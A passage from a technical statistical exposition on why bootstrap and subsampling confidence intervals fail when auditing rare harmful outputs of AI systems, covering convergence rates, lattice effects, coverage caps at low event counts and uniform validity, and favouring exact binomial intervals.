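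$$k=\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.025^2}\approx 2{,}950.$$

Subsets of 2,000 would then require an audit of 5.9 million outputs. With 40,000 outputs, each subset could hold at most 13, and at a rate of 1% about 88% of the subsets would contain no events. Even a distance of 0.025 is coarse, because it equals the share that a 95% interval cuts off at each end.

The true errors are usually much smaller than the bound. When Pitcan simulated the sample variance for data sets of 50 to 5,000 values, Hoeffding's bound was about 6.6 times the error that 95% of the data sets stayed within. The bound is useful for proving that the sampling error vanishes for any estimator, but it is too loose for auditors to judge how accurate a particular interval is.

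Drawing more random subsets does not help much either. Pitcan gives a bound for U-statistics computed from B random subsets. One part of the bound depends on the number of blocks and the other on B. With 20 blocks and 10,000 random subsets, the parts are 0.33 and 0.015 at 95% confidence, and more subsets would reduce only the second part. For analysts who can compute only a few subsets, *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) proposes a modified interval with bounds on its coverage for a finite B.

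The distance t in Hoeffding's bound is the gap between two probabilities, the share of subsets below a threshold and the chance that a fresh sample falls below it. A t of 0.025 does not mean that the observed rate of harmful outputs is within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate, or that the interval's coverage is within 2.5 points of 95%. The centering and size errors remain, and the proof only shows that they vanish in the limit. So the subsampling interval, unlike the exact interval, has no guaranteed coverage at any particular sample size. Hoeffding's inequality can also bound the distance between S/n and p directly at every sample size, but that is a separate method that does not use subsets.

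Subsampling also misses any error that all the subsets share. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) combines many estimates of one quantity. When the true spread among the quantities behind these estimates is zero, the ordinary bootstrap fails and subsampling is valid. But if the estimates have individual biases that do not average out fast enough, the subsampling interval is too narrow. The combined estimate from each subset contains the same bias as the full-sample estimate, so the bias cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A judge's consistent errors cancel in the same way.

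### An example: the highest score

The sample maximum is a standard case of bootstrap failure. Suppose a judge gives every output a severity score, and the auditors want to know the highest score the system can reach. For simplicity, assume the scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown ceiling θ. The natural estimate of θ is M, the highest score among the n audited outputs.

M is always below θ, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The probability that n(θ − M) exceeds x is the probability that all n scores are below θ − x/n:

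$$P\big(n(\theta-M)>x\big)=\left(1-\frac{x}{n\theta}\right)^n\longrightarrow e^{-x/\theta}.$$

The limit is an exponential distribution with mean θ. It is smooth, and the probability that the estimate is exactly right is zero.

In the bootstrap, the estimate from a resampled data set equals M whenever that data set includes the output with the highest score. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. The bootstrap distribution therefore puts about 63.2% of its probability on zero error, however many outputs the auditors collect, and the rest on errors from the next few scores. Bickel and colleagues prove for the closely related case of a minimum that the bootstrap distribution does not converge to a fixed limit, because it continues to depend on where the few most extreme values fall.

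The interval's coverage depends on which version of the bootstrap the auditors use. If they take the middle 95% of the recomputed maxima, the interval ends at M, which is below θ, so its coverage is zero. If they instead subtract the quantiles of the bootstrap errors from the estimate, as in subsampling, the interval starts at M and extends upward by the distance between the highest and fourth-highest scores. It misses θ when the gap between M and θ is larger than the three gaps between the top four scores combined. These four gaps behave like independent draws from the same exponential distribution, so this happens one time in eight. Coverage is therefore 87.5% instead of 95%, and it does not improve with more data.

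Suppose the auditors take subsets of 100 from 10,000 outputs. Only 1% of the subsets include the highest score, so the false lump at zero nearly disappears. In general, its size is b/n, which shrinks to zero under the usual conditions. The distances from M down to the other subsets' highest scores are distributed much like the distance from θ down to the highest score in an audit of 100 outputs. Because the rate of convergence is n, the auditors multiply these distances by b/n, or 0.01. The lower end of the interval is M plus 1% of the distance from M to the third-highest score, and the upper end is M plus 1% of the distance from M to the 361st-highest. The interval contains θ about 95.2% of the time.

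Another remedy is to keep resampling n observations, but from a better estimate of the distribution. Bickel and colleagues note that smoothing the data slightly before resampling can repair the bootstrap for a minimum, but they find it less clear which estimate to use in some of their other examples. Subsampling does not require the analyst to diagnose the bootstrap's failure.

### The m-out-of-n bootstrap

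The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m observations with replacement, where m is much smaller than n, and rescales the results as in subsampling. A resample this small has only about an m/n chance of including the highest score, so, like subsampling, the method works for a maximum, where the ordinary bootstrap fails.

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate N of them and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The researchers wanted to estimate how likely each final answer was to be selected this way. Full-size bootstrap samples would have assigned a probability of at least 63.2% to the answer already selected, whatever its true probability. They instead drew smaller sets of m answers with replacement, picked the highest-scoring answer in each, and returned the one picked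 most often. This improved on the usual method in 25 of 30 test setups. They also proved that, under mild assumptions on the rewards, the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones if m grows and m/N shrinks to zero.

Unlike subsampling, the bootstrap can draw the same observation more than once. Drawing 2,000 times with replacement from 40,000 outputs produces about 50 repeated pairs on average, while 100 draws usually produce none. Bickel and colleagues show that the two methods agree in large samples when the number of draws is small compared with the square root of the sample size, because repeats are then too rare to matter.

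For a plain event rate, repeats do no harm at larger sizes either. The number of events in a resample is binomial with rate S/n instead of hypergeometric. With 400 events in 40,000 outputs and m = 2,000, the binomial 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are 12 and 29, the same as with subsampling, so the interval is also 0.899% to 1.089%. The binomial variance also lacks the factor 1 − b/n that makes subsampling intervals slightly too narrow.

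Repeats do matter for some estimators, such as the share of a chatbot's outputs that are exact copies of another output. If the 40,000 audited outputs contain no copies, a resample of 2,000 drawn with replacement would still give an estimate of about 5%. Subsets drawn without replacement would correctly show none. Bickel and colleagues use a similar example to explain why the m-out-of-n bootstrap also requires that about √m repeats not change the estimate much. *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026) likewise has the same requirements for the growth of m under both methods, but makes additional regularity assumptions for the version with replacement.

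Bickel and colleagues nevertheless see advantages in drawing the smaller samples with replacement, including easier simulation, and report that this works in all known realistic cases of bootstrap failure. Where the ordinary bootstrap already works, using smaller samples loses some accuracy, whether they are drawn with or without replacement.

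## How slowly the error shrinks

A subsampling interval is accurate if the subsampling distribution is close to the true distribution of the estimator's rescaled error. Statisticians usually measure the approximation error as the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities of falling below the same threshold. With an approximation error of 0.02, a threshold meant to cut off the highest 2.5% might cut off anything from 0.5% to 4.5%.

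A large subsample size b leaves few separate subsets, so the result depends a lot on chance features of the audit. For example, 40,000 outputs can be split into 20 separate subsets of 2,000 but only four of 10,000. Reducing b gives more subsets, but each behaves less like the full sample.

Politis (2021) describes this trade-off in *Scalable subsampling*. Averaged over repeated audits, the subsampling distribution is approximately the distribution for samples of size b. Its variance around that average is at most of order b/n, so its typical fluctuation is at most of order √(b/n). Computing the estimate on more overlapping runs of outputs reduces the constant in front of b/n, but only down to a limit, and doesn't change the order.

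### Published rates of convergence

For data with a time order, Bertail and Politis, in *Extrapolation of Subsampling Distribution Estimators*, find an error of about n^(−1/4). They study the average of a series divided by an estimate of its standard error, and they assume that the dependence between observations fades exponentially fast. Leaving out logarithms, the fluctuation is of order √(b/n), and the mismatch between samples of size b and n is of order 1/√b. A larger b increases the fluctuation and reduces the mismatch, so the best order comes from making them equal:

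$$\sqrt{\frac bn}=\frac1{\sqrt b}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b=\sqrt n,\qquad \text{error}\approx n^{-1/4}.$$

In a log of 40,000 conversations, b would be 200 and each term about 0.07. Halving the error would take 16 times as many conversations, or 640,000.

Other estimators have other rates because their mismatch terms differ. For the minimum of a sample, the mismatch is of order 1/b. Bickel and colleagues report that if the data's distribution meets a smoothness condition, the best b is of order n^(1/3) and the error is of order n^(−1/3). The ordinary bootstrap fails for the square of a mean whose true value is zero. In that case, drawing small samples with replacement gives an error of order n^(−1/4), and they prove that no other sample size improves on that order.

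Subsampling compares worst with other methods when the estimator is well behaved. For the mean of independent observations, the normal approximation has an error of order n^(−1/2). The ordinary bootstrap reaches n^(−1) if the analyst studentizes the mean and the data meet certain smoothness conditions. According to Bertail and Politis, subsampling cannot do better than n^(−1/2) here, even with the finite population correction. Wu showed that it reaches this rate when the numbers of observations kept and left out are both proportional to n. But the general theory requires b/n to shrink to zero, and then the error shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2) unless the data have no skewness. Politis and colleagues explain this with the Berry-Esseen theorem, which gives an error of order b^(−1/2) for the subsets, compared with n^(−1/2) for the normal approximation.

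Using small samples reduces accuracy even when they are drawn with replacement. In *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of the Bootstrap Under Arbitrary Resampling Size*, Arcones (2003) found that the best resample size for the bootstrap of a mean is of order n.

These convergence rates all assume that the data's distribution stays fixed as n grows, and their constants can depend heavily on the event rate p. For an audit of 10,000 outputs, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, but at an event rate of 0.05% the audit yields only five events on average. To judge such an audit, we need convergence rates in terms of np, the expected number of events.

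### From outputs to events

The Berry-Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation at every sample size. Suppose X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, share one distribution and have mean zero and variance one. Let β be the average of |X|³, and let Z be the sum of the n values divided by √n. In the form given by He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, the theorem says that

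$$\big|P(Z\le x)-\Phi(x)\big|\le\frac{C\beta}{\sqrt n}\quad\text{for every }x,$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution and C is a constant that works for every distribution.

To apply this to an audit, we label each output 1 if it is an event and 0 if not, subtract p and divide by the standard deviation √(p(1−p)). The value of β is then (1−2p+2p²)/√(p(1−p)), which is close to 1/√p for a rare event. Bai and Lam use this to bound the error by

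$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}\approx\frac{C}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The number of outputs therefore affects the bound only through the expected count np. Ten thousand outputs at a rate of 1% and a million at 0.01% have almost the same bound, because the expected count is 100 in both cases.

Bai and Lam take C to be about 0.4748. He and Cheng use 0.4690 for all distributions and sample sizes. No constant below about 0.4097 can work. Schulz has proved that 0.4097 is enough at every n when the data have only two possible values, as event labels do, so auditors can use it. He and Cheng extend that constant to all other distributions, but only for sample sizes above a threshold that they put at about 2·exp(10¹⁷).

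With 400 expected events in 40,000 outputs, the error bound is about 0.020. With five expected events it is 0.18, which is too large to be useful for an interval that allows 2.5% at each end. To guarantee an error below 0.01, auditors would need about 1,700 expected events, or 3.4 million outputs at a rate of 0.05%.

Such a rule is hard to apply because auditors don't know np. Thirty observed events suggest that np is about 30, but Bai and Lam point out that this inference relies on an approximation, so the reasoning is circular. When outputs are independent, auditors can avoid this circularity by using the exact interval, which puts np between about 20 and 43 for 30 events in a large sample.

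The same bound controls the mismatch in subsampling. Samples of size b and n both have nearly normal errors, the first to within C/√(bp) and the second to within C/√(np). Their distributions can therefore differ by at most the sum of the two, and the term with b is the larger. So the mismatch is at most of order 1/√(bp), where bp is the expected number of events in a subset. Setting it equal to the fluctuation gives

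$$\sqrt{\frac bn}=\frac1{\sqrt{bp}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad bp=\sqrt{np},\qquad \text{error}\approx(np)^{-1/4}.$$

With 10,000 expected events, each subset should then contain about 100.

A plain rate does better, because the fluctuation across subsets and the error from centering on S/n largely cancel. This relies on using all subsets or a random selection from them. Runs of consecutive outputs give no such full cancellation, because the roughly n/b separate runs may by chance have an unusually wide or narrow spread. When the cancellation does occur, the main remaining cost of a large b is that subsets overlap with the full sample and vary too little. That error is of order b/n, so the balance becomes

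$$\frac bn=\frac1{\sqrt{bp}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad bp=(np)^{2/3},\qquad \text{error}\approx(np)^{-1/3}.$$

The normal approximation has an error of order (np)^(−1/2).

| Expected events (np) | Subsampling in general, (np)^(−1/4) | Subsampling for a plain rate, (np)^(−1/3) | Normal approximation, (np)^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.010 |

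In the general case, auditors would need 10,000 expected events to bring the scale of the error down to 0.1, which means 20 million outputs at a rate of 0.05%. Subsampling a plain rate would need 1,000 events, or two million outputs, and the normal approximation would need 100 events, or 200,000 outputs. Halving the error takes 16, eight and four times as many events, respectively.

These scaling arguments leave out all constants, so the table shows how the errors shrink, not how large they are. A value of 0.32 does not mean that a 95% interval has 63% coverage. In the earlier example with 400 events and subsets of 2,000 outputs, 1/√(bp) is 0.22, but the largest gap between the distributions for samples of 2,000 and 40,000 is about 0.06. The coverage error can be smaller still for a two-sided interval, because skewness makes the interval miss too often at one end and too rarely at the other,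 and these errors partly offset each other. An upper limit used alone has no second error to offset the first.

### The finite population correction

The finite population correction is the simplest fix, because it removes the b/n term. Without it, the interval is too narrow by a factor of √(1 − b/n). At b/n = 0.2, the interval is about 11% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval for a normally distributed estimate would cover the true value only 92% of the time.

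In simulations with independent data, Bickel and colleagues computed nominal 90% intervals for a smooth function of a mean and showed how much the narrowing matters.

| Sample size | Subsample size | Coverage without replacement | Coverage with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 82% | 88% |
| 100 | 16 | 86% | 88% |
| 400 | 40 | 88% | 90% |

They did not apply the correction. For a normal distribution, the factor √(1 − b/n) alone would reduce coverage to about 83%, 87% and 88%, almost exactly what they observed when sampling without replacement.

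With the correction, auditors estimating a plain rate can use a larger b. If b is a fixed fraction of n, the mismatch of 1/√(bp) is of order (np)^(−1/2), so it shrinks as fast as the error of the normal approximation, but no faster.

Bertail and Politis find that a correction of the same form is generally advisable for time-ordered data too. It reduces the error, but they could not tell whether it would improve the rate of their extrapolation method.

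### Interpolation and extrapolation

Two further repairs use the way the mismatch depends on b. They start from an Edgeworth expansion, which describes a distribution as its limit plus a series of ever smaller corrections. Let F_n be the distribution of a studentized mean for n independent observations. For data that meet the necessary conditions,

$$F_n(x)=\Phi(x)+\frac{q(x)}{\sqrt n}+\cdots,$$

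where q is a smooth function that depends mainly on the skewness of the data. With the finite population correction, the subsampling distribution L_b has the same leading terms with b in place of n:

$$L_b(x)=\Phi(x)+\frac{q(x)}{\sqrt b}+\cdots.$$

It has the right correction for skewness but makes it too large by a factor of √(n/b).

Interpolation shrinks that correction by mixing the subsampling distribution with its known limit:

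$$L_{\text{int}}(x)=\sqrt{\frac bn}\,L_b(x)+\left(1-\sqrt{\frac bn}\right)\Phi(x).$$

Mixing the subsampling distribution with the normal distribution gives the correct skewness term, q(x)/√n. With 40,000 observations and subsets of 2,000, the weights are 22% for the subsampling distribution and 78% for the normal. The remaining errors are of order 1/√(bn) and b/n^(3/2), which match when b is proportional to n^(2/3). *An Improvement of the Jackknife Distribution Function Estimator* (Booth and Hall, 1993) shows that this choice of b reduces the error from order n^(−1/2) to n^(−5/6), close to the bootstrap's n^(−1). *Second-order properties of an extrapolated bootstrap without replacement under weak assumptions* (Bertail, 1997) extends the approach from means to other statistics that have an Edgeworth expansion.

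The mixture requires the analyst to know the limit, but subsampling is most useful when the limit is unknown. For limits that are symmetric around zero, Politis and colleagues replace Φ in the mixture with the average of the subsampling distribution and its mirror image. For a mean, this gives an error of n^(−2/3) under the usual conditions, and the method remains valid in large samples for some heavy-tailed data whose limit isn't normal.

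Extrapolation requires no known limit. The analyst computes subsampling distributions at two sizes, b₁ and b₂, and combines them with weights w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

$$w_1+w_2=1,\qquad \frac{w_1}{\sqrt{b_1}}+\frac{w_2}{\sqrt{b_2}}=\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The first condition preserves the limit, whatever it is, and the second gives the skewness term the correct size. For n = 40,000, b₁ = 2,000 and b₂ = 500, the weights are 1.78 and −0.78. The analyst is extrapolating the change from subsets of 500 to subsets of 2,000 out to 40,000.

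Bertail and Politis prove that the error for a studentized mean is of order n^(−2/3) when both subset sizes are proportional to n^(2/3). Without the finite population correction, an error of order b₁/n remains, and extrapolation loses its advantage over the normal approximation. If the limit isn't normal or the Edgeworth expansion fails, the combined distribution still converges to the right limit, but not necessarily at the faster rate.

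The gains are smaller for time-ordered data. Given enough finite moments, the error shrinks at a rate of nearly n^(−2/3) for interpolation and nearly n^(−1/3) for extrapolation, compared with n^(−1/4) for a single subsampling distribution. The block bootstrap, which resamples whole runs of observations, can get close to n^(−3/4), but it needs at least 24 finite moments to improve on the order of the normal approximation, whereas interpolation needs only five.

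Bertail and Politis also tested the methods on short simulated series. In one test, each value depended on the previous one and the noise was strongly lopsided. They estimated a threshold that the studentized error should stay below 97.5% of the time. With 50 observations, the error stayed below the normal threshold 92.0% of the time, below the interpolated one 96.6% and below the extrapolated one 94.7%. With 100 observations, the figures were 94.0%, 97.4% and 97.7%.

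The analyst also has to know the order of the leading correction. If the data have no skewness, the 1/√n term vanishes and the normal approximation already has an error of order 1/n. Extrapolating as if the term were still there makes the estimate less accurate than the normal approximation. Bertail and Politis suggest estimating the order by comparing subsampling distributions at several values of b. They also mention problems with data confined to evenly spaced values, and event labels are confined in this way.

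### Why event labels break the refinements

The Edgeworth expansions above require Cramér's condition, which is that the absolute value of the average of e^(itX) stays below some number less than one as t grows. Here i is the square root of −1. If X is always 0 or 1, then e^(itX) equals one whenever t is a multiple of 2π, so the condition fails. It also fails for every other lattice distribution, meaning one whose possible values are evenly spaced.

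The reason is that the event count can only be a whole number, so its cumulative distribution rises in steps, which a smooth correction cannot reproduce. Near the mean, each step is about 0.4/√(np) high, or 2 percentage points for 400 expected events. The skewness correction shrinks at the same rate but is at most about 0.07/√(np), or 0.3 points, which is about a sixth of a step. He and Cheng's expansion has a separate term for the steps, equal to half a step. For a rare event, this term and the skewness correction together give a largest error of about 0.27/√(np) for the normal approximation.

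Interpolation gives the steps roughly the right height but puts them in the wrong places. In the example with 400 events, the subset counts have steps of about 9 percentage points, and a weight of 22% reduces these to 2 points, as in the true distribution. But after rescaling, the possible values for a subset of 2,000 are 4.5 times as far apart as those for the full sample. This leaves an error of order (np)^(−1/2), so the error shrinks no faster with interpolation than with the normal approximation.

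Extrapolation can make matters worse. With subsets of 2,000 and 500, the larger subsets have a weight of 1.78, which increases their 9-point steps to about 16 points. The smaller subsets have a negative weight, so the estimated cumulative probability can fall where it should rise.

The bootstrap also loses its usual advantage over the normal approximation when the data are event labels. Singh (1981), in *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of Efron's Bootstrap*, proved that the bootstrap is more accurate for a standardized mean, but only for data not confined to a lattice. Event labels are confined to one because each is 0 or 1. Lahiri (1993), in *Bootstrapping the studentized sample mean of lattice variables*, gave an example in which studentizing doesn't improve the rate of convergence for lattice data. He recovered the better accuracy with a modified bootstrap that smooths the estimator itself.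 For a simple rate of independent outputs, auditors can avoid the problem with the exact interval, which uses the binomial distribution and so accounts for the discreteness of the event count.

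## What happens when the audit finds few events or none

Suppose auditors apply the subsampling formulas to the audit with five harmful outputs among 10,000, using subsets of 500. A subset contains a quarter of an event on average. About 77% of the subsets contain no event, 20% contain one and 2% contain more. The 2.5% quantile of the subset count K is therefore 0, and the 97.5% quantile is 1. The endpoints are

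$$0.0005-0.2236\times(0.002-0.0005)=0.000165,\qquad 0.0005+0.2236\times(0.0005-0)=0.000612.$$

The subsampling interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.061%, while the exact interval runs from 0.016% to 0.117%. The lower limits match, but the subsampling upper limit is about half the exact one. The subsampling interval excludes a true rate of 0.08%, although an audit of this size would find five or fewer events 19% of the time at that rate. For a service with a billion responses a day, the auditors would report an upper limit of 610,000 harmful outputs daily, when the data are compatible with almost 1.2 million.

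### The cap on the upper limit

The upper limit is too low because a subset cannot contain fewer than zero events. The upper endpoint depends on K_low, the 2.5% quantile of K, and setting K_low to its smallest possible value gives

$$\text{upper}=\frac Sn+\sqrt{\frac bn}\left(\frac Sn-\frac{K_{\text{low}}}{b}\right)\le\left(1+\sqrt{\frac bn}\right)\frac Sn.$$

When b is 5% of n, the upper limit is at most 1.22 times the observed rate. It reaches this cap whenever at least 2.5% of the subsets contain no events. Each event has a 95% chance of being left out of a random subset, so with S events, about 0.95^S of the subsets contain none. That share stays above 2.5% up to about 71 events. An audit with one event therefore gets the same 22% margin as an audit with 71, although the exact upper limits are 5.6 and 1.26 times the observed rate, respectively.

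The confidence level hardly affects the upper limit in this range. With five events, every nominal level above about 23%, including 99.9%, gives the same upper limit of 0.061%, because the relevant quantile of K is always zero.

The estimated standard error of a rare event's rate is about √S/n, so the upper limit is at most √(bS/n) standard errors above the observed rate, where bS/n is the average number of events per subset. In the example, bS/n is 0.25, so the upper limit is only half a standard error above the observed rate. A 95% interval based on the normal distribution extends 1.96 standard errors above the observed rate, and a subsampling interval can reach that far only if the subsets average at least 3.84 events.

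Smaller subsets lower the cap, which approaches the observed rate as b/n shrinks to zero, as the theory requires. Larger subsets raise the cap, but it stays below twice the observed rate for every b smaller than n. For seven or fewer events, the exact upper limit is more than twice the observed rate, so no subset size can reach it. Politis and colleagues introduced a version that divides by √n − √b instead of √n. When b/n is 0.05, this raises the cap from 1.22 to 1.29 times the observed rate, which moves the upper limit in the example only from 0.061% to 0.064%.

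### Coverage by event count

The cap also limits the coverage. The interval misses the true rate whenever the cap lies below it, so

$$\text{coverage}\le P\left(S\ge\frac{np}{1+\sqrt{b/n}}\right).$$

For rare, independent events, the event count nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count np. If the expected count is five and auditors find four events, the interval's upper limit can't exceed the equivalent of 4.9 events, so the interval misses the true rate. It can contain the true rate only if they find at least five, which happens 56% of the time. The table gives this maximum coverage for a nominal 95% interval with b/n = 0.05.

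| Expected events (np) | Fewest events that allow the interval to reach the true rate | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 9 | 67% |
| 20 | 17 | 78% |
| 50 | 41 | 91% |

The true coverage is slightly lower, because the lower end of the interval sometimes lies above the true rate. For up to 20 expected events, this lowers coverage by at most about one more percentage point. The exact interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time in every row.

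The ceiling changes in jumps because the event count is a whole number. With 4.8 expected events instead of five, four observed events would be enough, and the ceiling would be 71%. Dividing by √n − √b also affects the ceiling unevenly, raising it from 67% to 78% at ten expected events but leaving it unchanged at one and three.

As the expected number of events drops below one, the subsampling interval's maximum possible coverage falls toward zero. OpenAI's researchers measured a rate of 3.7 cases of unsafe help with self-harm per 100,000 responses. At that rate, an audit of 10,000 responses would find 0.37 events on average, and the interval could cover the true rate at most 31% of the time.

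### Zero events

If the audit finds no events, every subset has a rate of zero, and the interval is the single point 0, as with the bootstrap. Changing the subset size or drawing more subsets does not change this.

When an audit finds no events, the subsampling interval collapses to zero and misses every true rate above zero. This happens in 37% of audits when one event is expected and in 5% when three are expected. For zero events in 10,000 outputs, the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0% to 0.037%. An auditor who reported the subsampling interval instead would present the result as perfectly precise, even though finding no events gives the least information about the rate.

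### Dividing by each subset's standard error

Studentizing helped in the earlier example with 400 events, but it fails with five, because 77% of the subsets contain no events and their studentized differences require division by zero.

The result depends on how the software handles division by zero. If it treats a negative number divided by zero as minus infinity, the 2.5% quantile is minus infinity and the upper limit is infinite, which for a rate means 100%. That limit is valid but uninformative, and auditors would get it for any audit with up to about 71 events.

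If the software drops the undefined values, it keeps only the subsets with at least one event. Even one event gives a subset a rate of 0.2%, four times the observed rate of 0.05%, so the remaining differences between subset and observed rates are all positive. The interval then runs from 0.022% to 0.033%, entirely below the observed rate. If the software replaces the undefined values with zero, the upper limit equals the observed rate. If the whole audit finds no events, the full-sample standard error is also zero, and the method cannot produce a useful interval.

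### Pointwise and uniform validity

These failures do not contradict the theorem that subsampling intervals are valid in large samples. The theorem fixes the true rate and then lets the audit grow. At a rate of 0.01%, an audit of 10,000 outputs expects one event, an audit of a million expects 100, and coverage eventually approaches 95%. This is pointwise validity:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}P_p(p\in C_n)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for each fixed }p,$$

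where C_n is the interval from an audit of n outputs. Auditors don't know the rate, so they can't tell whether their audit is large enough. They need uniform validity, in which the guarantee holds for the worst possible rate at each sample size:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_p P_p(p\in C_n)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Subsampling is not uniformly valid for event rates. With a million outputs, coverage may be good at a rate of one in 10,000, but it is at most 63% at a rate of one in a million. A larger audit has the same problem at lower rates.

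Romano and Shaikh (2012), in *On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap*, give a short argument that the bootstrap's worst-case coverage is zero. They use a success probability close to one, but the argument is the same for an event rate close to zero. Choose any small number δ and a rate p for which

$$(1-p)^n=1-\delta.$$

For any small δ > 0, there is a positive event rate p at which an audit of n outputs finds no events with probability 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this rate is about one in a million. If the audit finds no events, the bootstrap interval contains only zero and misses p, so its coverage is at most δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, the worst-case coverage is zero at every sample size. The same argument applies to subsampling, because subsets of an audit without events contain no events either.

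Romano and Shaikh use this example to show that two distributions can be close overall without having close quantiles, which an interval depends on. At such a low rate, the true distribution of the estimator's error has almost all its probability near zero, while the bootstrap distribution has all of it exactly at zero. By a standard measure, the two are very close for every possible rate, yet the interval still misses the true rate.

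They also show that the bootstrap regains uniform validity if the true rate is known to be at least a fixed distance from both zero and one. This helps little in auditing for rare failures, because the auditor would have to assume that the rate isn't extremely low before measuring it.

For subsampling, Romano and Shaikh reduce the question to one condition: the rescaled errors in samples of size b and size n must have nearly the same distribution, for all possible rates at once. In the notation used earlier,

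$$\sup_p\,\sup_x\,|J_b(x)-J_n(x)|\longrightarrow 0.$$

This condition has been proved sufficient for uniform validity when the subsets are compared with the true rate. It has also been proved necessary, because without it coverage must fail at some nominal level.

Event rates violate the condition because the lowest possible rescaled error depends on the sample size. It is −√b·p for a subset with no events and −√n·p for a full sample with none, which is 4.5 times as far from zero when b/n is 0.05. At that ratio, an audit with five expected events has a rescaled error lower than any subset can produce if it finds three or fewer, which happens 27% of the time. If the audit grows while the expected count stays at five and b/n shrinks toward zero, the chance of an error this low rises to 44%, the probability of finding fewer than five events.

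Romano and Shaikh prove uniform validity for studentized means. They assume, roughly, that observations many standard deviations from the mean account for a negligible share of the variance, and that the same cutoff for "many" works for every distribution under consideration. Event labels violate this assumption when the rate can be arbitrarily low. At a rate of 0.05%, each event lies about 45 standard deviations above the mean, and events account for 99.95% of the variance.

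### Parameters near a boundary

Event rates share this problem with other parameters that may lie close to a boundary. In *Asymptotic Size and a Problem with Subsampling*, Andrews and Guggenberger (2009) study estimators and tests whose limiting distribution changes abruptly at some parameter value. They show that in some examples, but not others, both subsampling and the m-out-of-n bootstrap have error rates above the nominal level in the limit.

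An earlier version, Andrews and Guggenberger (2005), illustrates this with a normal mean θ that can't be negative. The estimator is the sample mean, or zero if the sample mean is negative. θ is 0.15, the standard deviation of each observation is 1, the sample has 100 observations and each subset has ten. The full-sample estimate is zero about 7% of the time, but a subset estimate is zero about 32% of the time because subset means vary more. The subset estimates therefore behave as if the true mean were closer to the boundary than it is.

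This distorts only one side of the distribution. Subsets reproduce the chance of large overestimates well, so the lower end of the interval is reliable. They understate how far the full-sample estimate can fall below the true mean, so the upper limit is too low. As for an event rate, the upper limit is capped at 1 + √(b/n) times the estimate, or 1.32 times here. It covers the true mean only about 64% of the time, even though the data are perfectly normal, so whole-number event counts are not the only cause of the problem.

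Andrews and Guggenberger stress that more data do not remove the problem, because a parameter can always lie close to the boundary relative to the precision of the sample. They identify two situations to check. In the first, the boundary affects the full sample, as in an audit with five expected events. In the second, the full sample is large enough to avoid this effect but the subsets are not, as in an audit with 60 events and only three per subset. The upper limit in that audit still equals the cap.

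The loss of coverage can be much larger in other problems. *Incorrect asymptotic size of subsampling procedures* (2009) describes a subsampling interval whose worst-case coverage is zero in the limit, whatever its nominal level. The interval is based on an estimator that first selects a model from the data, or equivalently pulls small estimates to a particular value. An audit that reported every rate below some threshold as zero could have the same problem.

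### Possible remedies

One option is to require many events in each subset. Suppose auditors want 30 expected events per subset, and each subset contains 5% of the audit's outputs (b/n = 0.05). If one output in 10,000 is an event, each subset needs 300,000 outputs and the full audit needs six million. At 3.7 events per 100,000 outputs, the full audit needs about 16 million.

The expected number of events in the six-million-output audit is 600. If the audit finds exactly 600, the subsampling upper limit is 0.01075%, compared with an exact limit of 0.01083%. The cap no longer matters, but the subsampling limit still falls below the true rate about 3.7% of the time instead of 2.5%. Even with a sample this large, subsampling gives a slightly worse interval for a plain rate than the exact method, which auditors can compute directly.

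Auditors can't know in advance how many outputs will produce 600 events. Bai and Lam study a design that continues sampling until it reaches a chosen number of events, with an exact interval adapted to that stopping rule. This avoids ending with too few events, but the audit might never finish if the rate is extremely low. Stopping at 30 events would not be enough for subsampling, because subsets containing 5% of the outputs would have only 1.5 events on average.

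The symmetric interval does better than the equal-tailed one in some audits, because subsets with unusually many events can raise its upper limit. With five events in 10,000 outputs and b = 500, it runs from 0.016% to 0.084%. But its upper limit jumps from 0.099% with seven events to 0.152% with eight, because the quantile that sets the width moves from subsets with one event to subsets with two. The exact upper limits for seven and eight events are 0.144% and 0.158%. The symmetric interval's coverage is about 95% at five expected events but only 75% at ten. With no events, it also contains only zero.

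The symmetric version has no general theoretical guarantee either. According to *Applications of subsampling, hybrid, and size-correction methods* (2010), both equal-tailed and symmetric subsampling intervals can have too little coverage for a regression parameter near a lower boundary. In that model, hybrid intervals have the correct coverage in the limit. Andrews and Guggenberger (2009) introduced these hybrids, which use either the subsampling critical value or a fixed one, whichever gives the wider interval.

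A hybrid of this kind would not make a rare-event audit reliable. With five events, the hybrid would improve on subsampling, because the usual normal interval has an upper limit of 0.094%. But the normal interval also has zero width when there are no events, so with one expected event the hybrid's coverage still could not exceed 63%.

For a plain rate of independent outputs, the remaining option is the exact upper limit. If auditors also want to report a subsampling interval, they can use the larger of the two upper limits, which keeps the exact limit's guarantee. In a small audit, the larger limit will nearly always be the exact one, so subsampling will rarely change the safety claim.

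### What a zero-harm result can establish

A result of zero events is still evidence, and its strength depends on which rates the auditors want to tell apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares an elevated rate p_u with an acceptable rate p_s and asks how much a clean result should shift belief between them. The answer is the likelihood ratio, the probability of finding no events at the elevated rate divided by the same probability at the acceptable rate:

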